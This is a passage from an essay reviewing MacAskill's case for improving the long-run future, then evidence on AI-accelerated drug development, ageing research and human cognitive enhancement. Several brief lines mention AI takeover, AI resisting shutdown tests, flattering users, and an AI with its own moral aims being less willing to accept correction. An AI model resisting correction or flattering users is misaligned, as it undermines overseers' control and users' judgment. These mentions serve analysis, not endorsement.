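He also thinks that people who worry about AI takeover already accept part of his argument. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who calls this a long-run disaster is judging that its civilisation would be worse than ours. If people can make that judgment, he sees no strong reason why they couldn't also compare two human futures. This is a fair challenge, but it is easier to see that a civilisation devoted to paperclips would be bad than to rank two human constitutions.

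MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. The mechanisms he describes make it plausible that some early choices would last, but they don't show which choices would still look good after a million years.

### Viatopia

MacAskill wants people to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He prefers this to picking one future and building it, because he thinks people have almost no idea what the best future would be like. In viatopia, he suggests, there would be very little existential risk, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be open, and society would make major decisions thoughtfully. Ord's Long Reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look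 like.

Viatopia is like a good university education for someone who doesn't yet know what career she wants. She can still prepare well, but she needs some idea of what counts as good preparation. People who reject open debate, or who think they already know God's will, would not see viatopia as neutral.

MacAskill's practical proposals fall into two groups. Some would keep options open:

- Developers would train AI to refuse to help with coups, and armies would buy it from several suppliers so that no single company could control them.
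- Governments would delay large claims on resources in space.
- New global institutions would expire unless members renewed them. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under interim agreements, and this helped to bring other countries in.
- The leading countries would slow the intelligence explosion, perhaps by agreeing limits on new chips or power stations.

The others would improve choices that people can't put off. MacAskill wants early public debate about what rights digital minds should have, better voting systems, and AI that helps people reason instead of flattering them. He wants AI to have good values as well as be obedient, so that it pushes back when a user asks for something unwise and behaves less badly if it escapes control. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he argued that people are neglecting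 this opportunity.

He presents all of these as possibilities and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. Some also conflict with each other. For example, a country that races ahead so that it has room to slow down later might provoke the race it hopes to avoid.

### Whether the work would achieve anything

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view concerns tractability, or how much progress extra work would bring. He and Trammell guess that the problem of quality is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected. But he claims only that the two deserve a similar amount of work, because quality may be much harder to improve.

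He and Trammell give several reasons for doubt. Safety campaigners can appeal to most people's wish not to be killed, but hardly anyone worries about how distant galaxies are used. A single company can stockpile protective masks, whereas governments would have to agree on rules for space or digital minds. The work may also come too late, since AI safety took many years to grow into a field and superintelligence could arrive before the study of these questions has matured.

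In reply, they argue that problems usually differ less in tractability than in size or neglect. On the 80% and 10% figures, closing about 0.03% of the gap in quality does as much good as closing 1% of the gap in survival. But nobody can measure such a small improvement. A safety researcher can test whether a model resists being shut down, but no experiment will show whether a clause in a space treaty improved the next million years. Replying to a comment on his summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, MacAskill called this "exploratory work" and agreed that its tractability was still unclear.

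Some of his proposals depend on this larger argument more than others. Stopping a small group from using AI to seize a country would be worthwhile even if the effects lasted only fifty years, and people can support it without having any view about galaxies. Proposals about who should own other star systems are much harder to justify if the larger argument fails.

### Whether aligned AI would settle the matter

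Perhaps work on the quality of the future could wait for aligned superintelligence. If AI reasons about ethics better than any philosopher, people could ask it which future is best and follow its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was valuable and doing it.

They agree that AI could clear up many disputes that rest on factual or logical errors. But the developers and users of an aligned AI may not intend to use it to find out what is good. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme, not whether it is mistaken. People may also reject advice they expect to be correct. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that years of moral reflection would persuade him to give the money to strangers, but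 still buy the present.

Developers could instead build AI that tries to discover what is good and acts on it. MacAskill would like some movement in this direction but doubts that companies will go far, since they want products that behave predictably. He also accepts that this approach is less safe, because an AI with moral aims of its own may be less willing to let people correct it.

The objection is most convincing about research. If nobody can claim another galaxy before superintelligence arrives, little is lost by leaving the ethics of owning one for better minds to study later. The objection is much less convincing about power, because a small group in control of the first aligned superintelligence could settle who rules before anyone else could consult it.

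## Whether AI can speed up medicine and slow ageing: the evidence

How much people would lose by waiting for superintelligence depends on how much faster medicine could improve with it than without it. Amodei expects research to go about ten times as fast once powerful AI exists. Modest results from earlier systems can't refute that forecast, but they show which parts of medical research AI already shortens and which take as long as before.

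### What AI had done for patients by late 2026

The best evidence that AI helps patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI decided which mammograms needed one reader and which needed two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rate of false alarms was the same. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

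It is less clear how many lives this saves, because the researchers did not measure deaths. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, or about 74 more in a group of 53,000. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, which is only about 11 fewer and could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that would have surfaced later or would never have caused harm.

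The trial also shows that a fast technology can take years to evaluate. Software can read a mammogram almost at once, but the first women joined in April 2021 and the main result appeared in January 2026. The researchers had to wait up to two years after each screening to learn which women had a cancer the readers had missed.

Good AI does not help much if doctors use it badly. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic problems, while doctors without it scored 74%. The model scored 92% on its own. In another study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before they started using AI. After they had got used to it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so something else that changed between them may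 explain the drop.

### Drugs and proteins that AI helped to design

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further in development than any other drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The disease scars the lungs until patients can't breathe, and existing drugs only slow it. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick out a protein called TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. Going from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024).

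Drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety in a few dozen people, phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase III tests whether the drug works, usually in hundreds or thousands. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase IIa trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

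Those averages are very uncertain because only 18 patients were on that dose and 17 on placebo. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true difference between slightly below zero and about 250 millilitres. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea. The researchers listed the small groups and short follow-up as limitations, as Drug Discovery and Development reported, and noted that all the patients lived in China.

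The phase III trial began in 2026. Insilico Medicine plans to enrol 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for a year (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The trial will run at 47 hospitals and clinics in China, and its main measure is how fast patients' lung capacity declines, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. In a September 2026 announcement from Insilico, the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, estimated that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase III if things went well, which would be 2029 or 2030. If AI had done its 18 months of work in a single afternoon, patients would get the drug in 2028 or 2029 instead.

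General-purpose AI can now do some of this early work. OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that attach to five medically important targets. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of the successes were for one target, and another target had only one success. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialised model proposed the chemical sequences, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. Earlier researchers reported higher success rates with a specialised design model, although these rates depend on how strictly people filter the designs before testing.

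OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that researchers could switch between tasks by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. This flexibility is the important change, and it is close to what Amodei means by a virtual biologist. But a protein that sticks to its target in a laboratory has passed only the first of many tests. It may still provoke the immune system, fail to reach the right tissue or do nothing useful once attached.

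No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Whether AI designed it is disputed. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls it AI-designed, but the company that discovered the drug combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

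China has conditionally approved a COVID-19 drug, Mprosevir, that AI helped to find. Researchers first used a chemical technique to narrow 49 billion compounds to more than 100 candidates. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine worked well, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. The team then took about three and a half years to get the drug from candidate to the end of human trials. That is quick, partly because COVID-19 patients recover or get worse within weeks.

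### Teslo's argument about trials

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he has confused a drug's chance of success with the length of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter trials now turn out to be safe and effective. Better design raises that share, but doctors must still recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course.

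A higher success rate could in principle deliver the whole tenfold speed-up in the number of treatments, even if no trial finished sooner, because the same trials would produce ten times as many new medicines if every drug succeeded instead of one in ten. There are early signs of improvement. According to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. At that rate, about 1.5 times as many drugs would get through phase II, although the 45% figure is based on few drugs.

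But approving drugs at ten times the usual rate would not amount to a century of progress in a decade. If trials take seven years, only drugs that enter them in the first three years of the decade will reach patients before it ends. The designers of those drugs could not have learned from each other's final results. In a normal century, researchers would go through more than a dozen seven-year rounds of trials, each drawing on the one before.

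Teslo also doubts that success rates can get close to 100% without many more early human trials. AI systems for drug design learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which are poor guides to human biology. Improving these systems therefore requires human data, which come from trials. She wants the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her informally that patients there get their first dose about twice as soon as in the United States.

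### What osteoporosis shows about strong and weak drugs

Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women, is a good test because researchers already have what AI is supposed to provide, a good way to predict how drugs will work in people. Rats that have had their ovaries removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and respond to drugs in much the same way. As a result, 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs still in late-stage development.

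She blames the cost of proving that a drug prevents fractures. Even women with weak bones rarely break one in a given year, so a phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Investors prefer diseases whose drugs can be tested faster. She cites a 2015 study of cancer drugs, which found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts short-term measures of success for blood cancers, but does so about half the time for solid tumours.

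A more effective drug can be tested in a smaller or shorter trial. Suppose 3% of patients on existing treatment would break a bone during a three-year trial. If a new drug prevents a quarter of those fractures, researchers need about 7,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If it prevents nine-tenths, they need about 350. A one-year trial of the stronger drug would need about 1,060 people in each group, because only 1% of patients on existing treatment would break a bone in that time.

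Amodei is therefore right that very strong effects can make trials smaller and shorter, even for a slow disease. But Teslo's example shows that a high success rate does not imply strong effects. Researchers can use the rats to predict whether a drug will work in women, but a drug that works may be only a little better than existing ones. If AI mainly helps companies avoid failures, osteoporosis trials will stay as they are. They will become quicker only if AI finds drugs that are far better than today's and that protect bones soon after patients start taking them.

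Governments could also pay for the trials that companies avoid. A billion dollars is not much to spend on a disease this common, but the trials would still take several years, because researchers would have to wait to see how many of the women broke bones.

### Why a strong drug can still need thousands of patients

The results for zasocitinib were about as strong as trial results get. In one phase III trial, 61.3% of patients on the drug had at least a 90% improvement in their psoriasis after 16 weeks, compared with 5% on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). About ten patients in each group would normally be enough to detect a difference that large, but Takeda, the drug's owner, submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients and followed skin clearance for up to a year.

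Most of those patients were included for reasons other than showing that the pill works, and the most important was probably to check its safety. If ten people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 26%. If 3,000 take it and none does, the risk is very unlikely to exceed 0.1%. These figures are the same however well the drug works. A person with terminal cancer might accept a 26% risk, but a person with a skin disease or a healthy person taking a pill against ageing would not.

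Paperwork also took time. Takeda announced in December 2025 that both trials had succeeded, but the FDA's decision is due more than a year later, even with priority review.

The COVID-19 vaccines, Amodei's main example, were developed and tested quickly, partly for reasons that don't apply to most drugs. The virus was spreading so fast that 170 of the about 43,000 people in the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine soon fell ill. Of those 170, 162 had received the placebo, so the trial gave a clear result within months. Governments also paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Society can therefore choose to remove some delays, as Teslo argues it should, but AI will not remove them just by designing a better molecule. Teslo mentions that researchers can also stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't think this is a general solution.

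Testing an excellent drug in people within one or two years looks achievable for infections, skin diseases and many cancers, if regulators cooperate. For diseases that develop over decades, testing that quickly would require either very strong treatments or reliable early measurements. Amodei's forecast that medicine will defeat most diseases within ten years of powerful AI is therefore much more plausible for some items on his list than for others.

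### Why curing diseases adds so few years

Even if AI cured every major disease on that list, life expectancy would rise much less than most people would guess. From about age 30, a person's risk of dying in the next year doubles roughly every eight years. Halving that risk at every age would therefore give each person the risk of someone about eight years younger and raise life expectancy by about eight years.

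More generally, if doctors eliminate a fraction *c* of deaths at every age, life expectancy rises by about

8 × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) years.

Cancer causes around a quarter of deaths in many rich countries. Curing all of it would add only about 3.3 years to life expectancy, because most people who die of it are old and would soon die of something else. If heart disease causes another quarter, curing both would add eight years. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 by curing diseases would require cutting the death rate at every age by 99.8%.

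The twentieth century's gains in life expectancy were larger because they came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. A baby saved from diphtheria gains about 80 years, whereas a man of 85 saved from a heart attack gains perhaps six. Few children in rich countries now die.

No medicine yet slows ageing in people, but one that did would delay all the diseases of old age together. If the risk of death after age 30 doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, life expectancy would rise from 80 to about 115. If ageing slowed to a third of its present speed, life expectancy would be about 145, a little short of Amodei's figure.

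The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries whose people live especially long. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024) reports that, overall, life expectancy had risen more slowly in recent years than before, as one would expect once most deaths happen in old age. It concludes that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to live to 100 unless ageing itself slows markedly.

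Others have reason to distrust such limits. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing supposed limits. In 1928 an American statistician put the limit at just under 65, which women in New Zealand had already exceeded. The biologist Steven Austad is even more optimistic. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that at least one person then alive would live to 150.

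None of this evidence supports projecting a life expectancy of 150 from past trends. Women in Japan live to about 87 on average, and even if life expectancy kept rising by three months a year, as in Oeppen and Vaupel's trend, it would take another 250 years to reach 150. Austad's bet requires only one person to live that long. Olshansky's team made an exception for treatments that slow ageing, so their study is not evidence against a forecast that AI will find some. The study weakens Amodei's argument based on the twentieth century but does not affect his argument based on biology.

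### Treatments that slow ageing in animals

Experiments in mice show that drugs can slow ageing in a mammal. In 2009 a joint study by three American laboratories found that rapamycin, a drug for transplant patients, lengthened the lives of mice by roughly 10%, even when treatment began late in life. Later experiments combined it with acarbose, a diabetes drug, and extended median lifespan by about 30%. In 2024 another team reported that blocking IL-11, an inflammatory protein, in middle-aged mice lengthened their lives by more than 20%.

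If the best of these results carried over fully to people, life expectancy would rise from 80 to about 104, but there are reasons to expect less. Severely restricting food can lengthen a mouse's life by a third or more, but when two American teams tried it on rhesus monkeys, only one found that the monkeys lived longer. Humans also live far longer than mice, which live for about two and a half years, so we may already have much of whatever protection these drugs give mice.

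Partial reprogramming is more ambitious, because it aims to make old cells young again instead of slowing their decline. Scientists can turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic stem cell by switching on four genes. If they switch on only three, for a limited time, an old cell seems to regain some youthful features while staying the same type of cell, such as a nerve cell or a skin cell. In 2020 a Harvard laboratory used this method to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and restore some of their sight.

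The first human trial began in June 2026 (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). Life Biosciences, a Boston company, plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. A virus carries the three genes into nerve cells in the eye. The genes are active only while the patient takes a common antibiotic, so doctors can end the treatment if something goes wrong. The main fear is that some cells will revert too far and become cancerous. The eye is a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to kill the patient.

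A good result would greatly help people with glaucoma, but it would not show that the method can extend life. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist whom Ledford interviewed, questions whether the treated cells are really "younger". The company's chief scientist says it is taking on "one age-related disease at a time" and is not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body.

In 2024 researchers reported that the same three genes had extended the remaining lives of very old mice by 109%, but this lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%. The mice were 124 weeks old when treatment began. Untreated mice lived about nine more weeks, and treated mice about eighteen and a half.

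### The problem of measuring ageing

Amodei accepts that it might take decades to show that an anti-ageing drug works, and this is true even of a very effective drug. Suppose a pill halves the speed of ageing, and researchers give it to 70-year-olds, about 2% of whom would otherwise die in the next year. After a year, the treated group is biologically only six months younger than the control group, so the pill has prevented hardly any deaths. Researchers would need about 1.7 million people in each group to detect the difference in deaths, or about 11,000 in each group with five years of follow-up.

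Amodei's argument that strong effects make trials short fails for drugs that slow ageing, because their benefits build up gradually, but it works for rejuvenation. If a treatment gave 70-year-olds the bodies of 50-year-olds, their death rate would fall by more than 80% straight away, and a one-year trial with about 670 people in each group could detect it.

For everything short of that, researchers need a biomarker, as Amodei says. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical tags on their DNA. These tags accumulate or disappear at particular places as people get older, and researchers can train a computer to recognise the pattern in blood samples. People whose estimated age is higher than their real age tend to die sooner, which suggests that the clocks measure something about health as well as age.

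This is not enough to show that turning back the clock makes anyone live longer. Hair also goes grey with age, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen life. Drug companies have made expensive mistakes of this kind. People with high levels of "good" cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised those levels by about 70%. But in a trial of about 15,000 patients, more people died in the group taking torcetrapib than in the group not taking it, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006.

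To validate a biomarker, researchers need trials of drugs that changed the outcome that matters, with both the biomarker and that outcome measured. Osteoporosis researchers had many such trials when they asked regulators to accept bone density in place of fractures. Persuading the regulators still took 12 years, which Teslo attributes to scattered data, weak incentives and a slow, opaque official process. Ageing researchers have no such trials, because nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people. Showing that one does would itself require a validated biomarker.

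AI could reduce this circular problem but not remove it. Researchers could use it to search data from decades of stored blood samples for signs that predict death or disability, then test in mice and dogs whether drugs that change those signs also extend life. They could also begin with outcomes that arrive sooner than death, such as falls, infections or a second chronic disease. But some people would still have to take the drug for years before anyone could be confident that the biomarker was reliable.

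Insilico Medicine says that patients who took rentosertib became biologically younger according to six independent ageing clocks. But the patients had an age-related lung disease, and a drug that relieved it might improve their blood markers without affecting how fast the rest of the body was ageing. If all six clocks respond to inflammation, for example, reducing it could lower every reading without lengthening the patients' lives.

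### Results that would favour the fast or the slow forecast

The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so a tenfold speed-up should eventually mean about 500. Approvals will rise late, because most of the drugs that will be approved in 2030 are already in human trials. Effect sizes in phase II trials will be informative much sooner. Zasocitinib made most psoriasis patients well. If other AI-designed drugs often do the same for diseases that now have only weak treatments, Amodei's reasoning about short trials will start to apply widely. If they fail less often but help patients only slightly more than existing drugs do, medicine will look like osteoporosis research on a larger scale.

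Results from rentosertib's phase III trial could come in 2028. A clear success would show that AI can find both a new cause of a disease and a drug that acts on it, which would support Amodei's forecast more than a better drug for a known target would. A failure would be weaker evidence against the forecast, since more than four in ten drugs fail at that stage and the AI that produced the molecule was far less capable than today's.

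Approval of zasocitinib in early 2027 would be weak evidence that AI can speed up medicine. Stronger evidence would be a drug for a common chronic disease going from its first human dose to approval in under three years without the urgency of a pandemic, or the FDA starting to accept new biomarkers in two or three years instead of twelve. If AI produces many more promising drugs but the average trial takes as long in 2030 as it does now, Teslo will have been right that the delay lies in trials.

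For ageing, the first sign of progress would be a treatment that makes mice live twice as long as usual. Current drugs add about 30%, and Amodei's forecast for people requires nearly 90%. Another would be evidence that partial reprogramming is safe in the eye and then in a larger organ such as the liver, where Life Biosciences has been testing it in animals. The most convincing result would be a one-year trial in which treated 70-year-olds died at the same rate as people twenty years younger. If nobody has a treatment worth testing that way several years after powerful AI arrives, a lifespan of 150 within the decade will be very unlikely.

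## Whether minds and moods can be raised above today's human range: the evidence

Bostrom and Pearce hope for more than a longer life with an ordinary mind and ordinary moods. Their hopes involve three claims that people often treat as one. There is good evidence that science can relieve mental illness and impairment, a little that it can move ordinary people to the top of the present human range, and almost none that it can take people past that range, unless we count what they can do with the help of machines.

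IQ scores give a rough idea of how far today's human range extends above the average. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15. About one person in a thousand scores above 146. If scores followed the same bell curve even at the extremes, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. An average person would need to gain about 46 points to join the top thousandth and about 95 to outscore everyone alive.

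### Stimulant drugs

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention disorders, and modafinil for people who can't stay awake. The first two raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that brain cells use to signal each other. Nobody knows exactly how any of the three might improve thinking in a healthy person.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of healthy, rested adults. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, which would be about 3 points on an IQ scale. Its largest effect was on recall, at 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 67th percentile on that kind of test. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. Ilieva and colleagues,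 in an earlier analysis that pooled methylphenidate with amphetamine, found a similar effect on delayed recall (0.45) and no clear benefit for working memory.

The main obstacle seems to be that these drugs mostly help people who have room to improve. According to the review *Pills or Push-Ups?*, modafinil does more for low performers than for high performers. The study *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that the drug improved volunteers' sense of wellbeing but left their thinking unchanged. Many of them already had nearly perfect scores on the attention tests, so the study could have missed a small gain in attention.

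The drugs look worse on harder tasks. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave people the knapsack problem, in which they must choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. On any of the three drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations than on placebo, but chose less valuable sets. People who did better than average on placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Chance alone would pull both groups towards the average, but not past it. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people work harder but more randomly.

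This may explain why users rate the drugs more highly than the evidence warrants. A pill that makes dull work bearable is useful the night before an exam, but it doesn't make anyone cleverer. Amodei's guess that chemists have missed many better drugs is still reasonable, because companies develop drugs for diseases and have had little reason to search for one that improves healthy minds.

### Choosing among embryos

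Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as height or IQ. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

*e* × 15 × *r*/√2 IQ points.

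Here *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, so *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The √2 appears because siblings' scores have only half the variance of unrelated people's scores. The factor *e* is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults and used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They found an average gain of about 2.5 points from selecting among five embryos and 3 from ten. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company Nucleus Genomics announced a better score in September 2026. The company said it explains about 19% of the variation between siblings and put the gain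 at about 5 points from five embryos and 7 from ten.

Others have estimated the method's upper limit if it relied on common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, took 14% as the most that any such score could explain within families. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent writer Gwern, used 33%. The formula reproduces all their figures fairly closely.

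| Score | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| The Infinitesimal's upper limit | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus Genomics | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Gwern's upper limit | 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |

Nucleus appears to have exceeded what should be a hard limit, probably largely because it adjusted for error in the test it used. The test is a short quiz, and the same person can score quite differently from one sitting to the next. If the quiz has a reliability of about 0.6, the genetic score explains only 11 or 12% of the variation in actual quiz results, and the gain from ten embryos falls to about 5.5 points. The adjustment is legitimate, since parents care about a child's ability rather than her quiz result, but the larger, adjusted figure is reliable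 only if the estimate of the error is.

Any particular child may turn out very differently from the average. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, average parents choose the best of ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range is 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of scoring below 100. The same team also studied large families with grown children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

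Doctors and regulators are sceptical too. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised against clinical use of such screening. Nine months later the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the cleverest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The review *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the evidence comes from models, not children. Parents might also select for something they don't want, because variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. Amodei raises a similar worry about screening against mental illness, though he thinks recent studies suggest people have overstated these links.

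Choosing among a thousand embryos would only about double the gain from choosing among ten. Parents could have conceived any of these embryos by chance, so a single round of selection moves children within the human range.

Repeated selection might go further, and it is the clearest genetic route past the human range. In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman considered turning cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combining these to make new embryos, and selecting again. They calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos each time might raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. This route rests entirely on extrapolation. Researchers have bred mice from lab-grown eggs, but nobody has had a child this way, and the calculation assumes that thousands of small genetic effects would keep adding up far beyond the people in whom scientists measured them.

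Selection also changes which child is born, as the islanders' choice about the sterilising drug did, rather than making anyone cleverer. On a person-affecting view, then, even a gain of 130 points would benefit no one now alive.

### Implants and copied brains

A brain-computer interface picks up the activity of neurons through electrodes and turns it into commands. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, described a 45-year-old man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. With 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, he could talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute, whereas people normally talk at about 150. The computer got 97.5% of the words right. Neuralink reported the same year that its first patient, paralysed below the shoulders, could control a cursor at about 8 bits a second, compared with about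 10 for someone using a mouse by hand.

These devices change the lives of people who have lost speech or movement. They offer a healthy person almost nothing, because she can already speak and type at least as well as they would let her, and a faster cursor wouldn't improve her ideas. Enhancement would require electrodes that improve thinking. The nearest result comes from a 2018 experiment on 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Researchers stimulated the brain whenever software predicted that a patient was about to fail to store a word, and recall improved by about 15%. A healthy person would probably have little reason to accept brain surgery for a gain of that size.

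Whole brain emulation would replace the brain with a computer model that reproduces the processes inside it, not just its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation of that person's brain would remember the event or know that it had forgotten. An emulation could in principle run faster than a living brain, and it could be altered and then restored if the change went badly.

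To build a computer model of a brain, scientists must map the wiring, which means slicing up a dead brain, and record what the neurons do while the animal is alive. They have complete wiring maps of a tiny worm and the adult fruit fly. In people, the largest piece mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, or one part in 1.4 million of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

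The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and human neurons are bigger and more tangled than those of a fish larva. The images would take up at least two billion terabytes before compression. AI already does much of the tracing, so these costs could keep falling quickly.

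Recording is harder, because it has to happen in a living brain. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, even in the worm. In mice the figure is about 1%. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of large brains to remain sparse for the foreseeable future, so researchers will need to learn in small animals how to infer what a neuron does from its structure. Nobody knows how much detail that requires. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. Amodei's virtual scientists would relieve that kind of shortage, though he too expects emulation to take longer than the ten years he considers.

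### AI as an outside aid

People using AI can already do things that nobody could do alone, and in that sense they exceed the human range. Even early chatbots helped with ordinary work. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did short writing tasks from their own fields, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better.

People can perform better while using AI, yet do worse without it than if they had never used it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised study of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils, some of whom practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4. These pupils did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without it, but 17% worse in a later exam where they couldn't use it. A second group used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in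 practice and about as well in the exam as pupils who had never had GPT-4.

Established skills may fade too, as they seem to have done among the colonoscopy doctors who got used to AI, most of whom had done thousands of procedures. But the school study is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the pupils at random, and it also shows that decline is avoidable. In a Harvard physics course, students who used a carefully designed AI tutor learned about twice as much as those in a well-taught class.

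The design that protects skill is slower and more annoying to use. A pupil who wants to finish her homework will prefer the answer to the hint, and a hospital that is paid for each procedure may also prefer the faster design. Losing a skill does little harm if the aid is always available and nearly always right, as with calculators, but it does more harm if people need the skill to notice the aid's mistakes.

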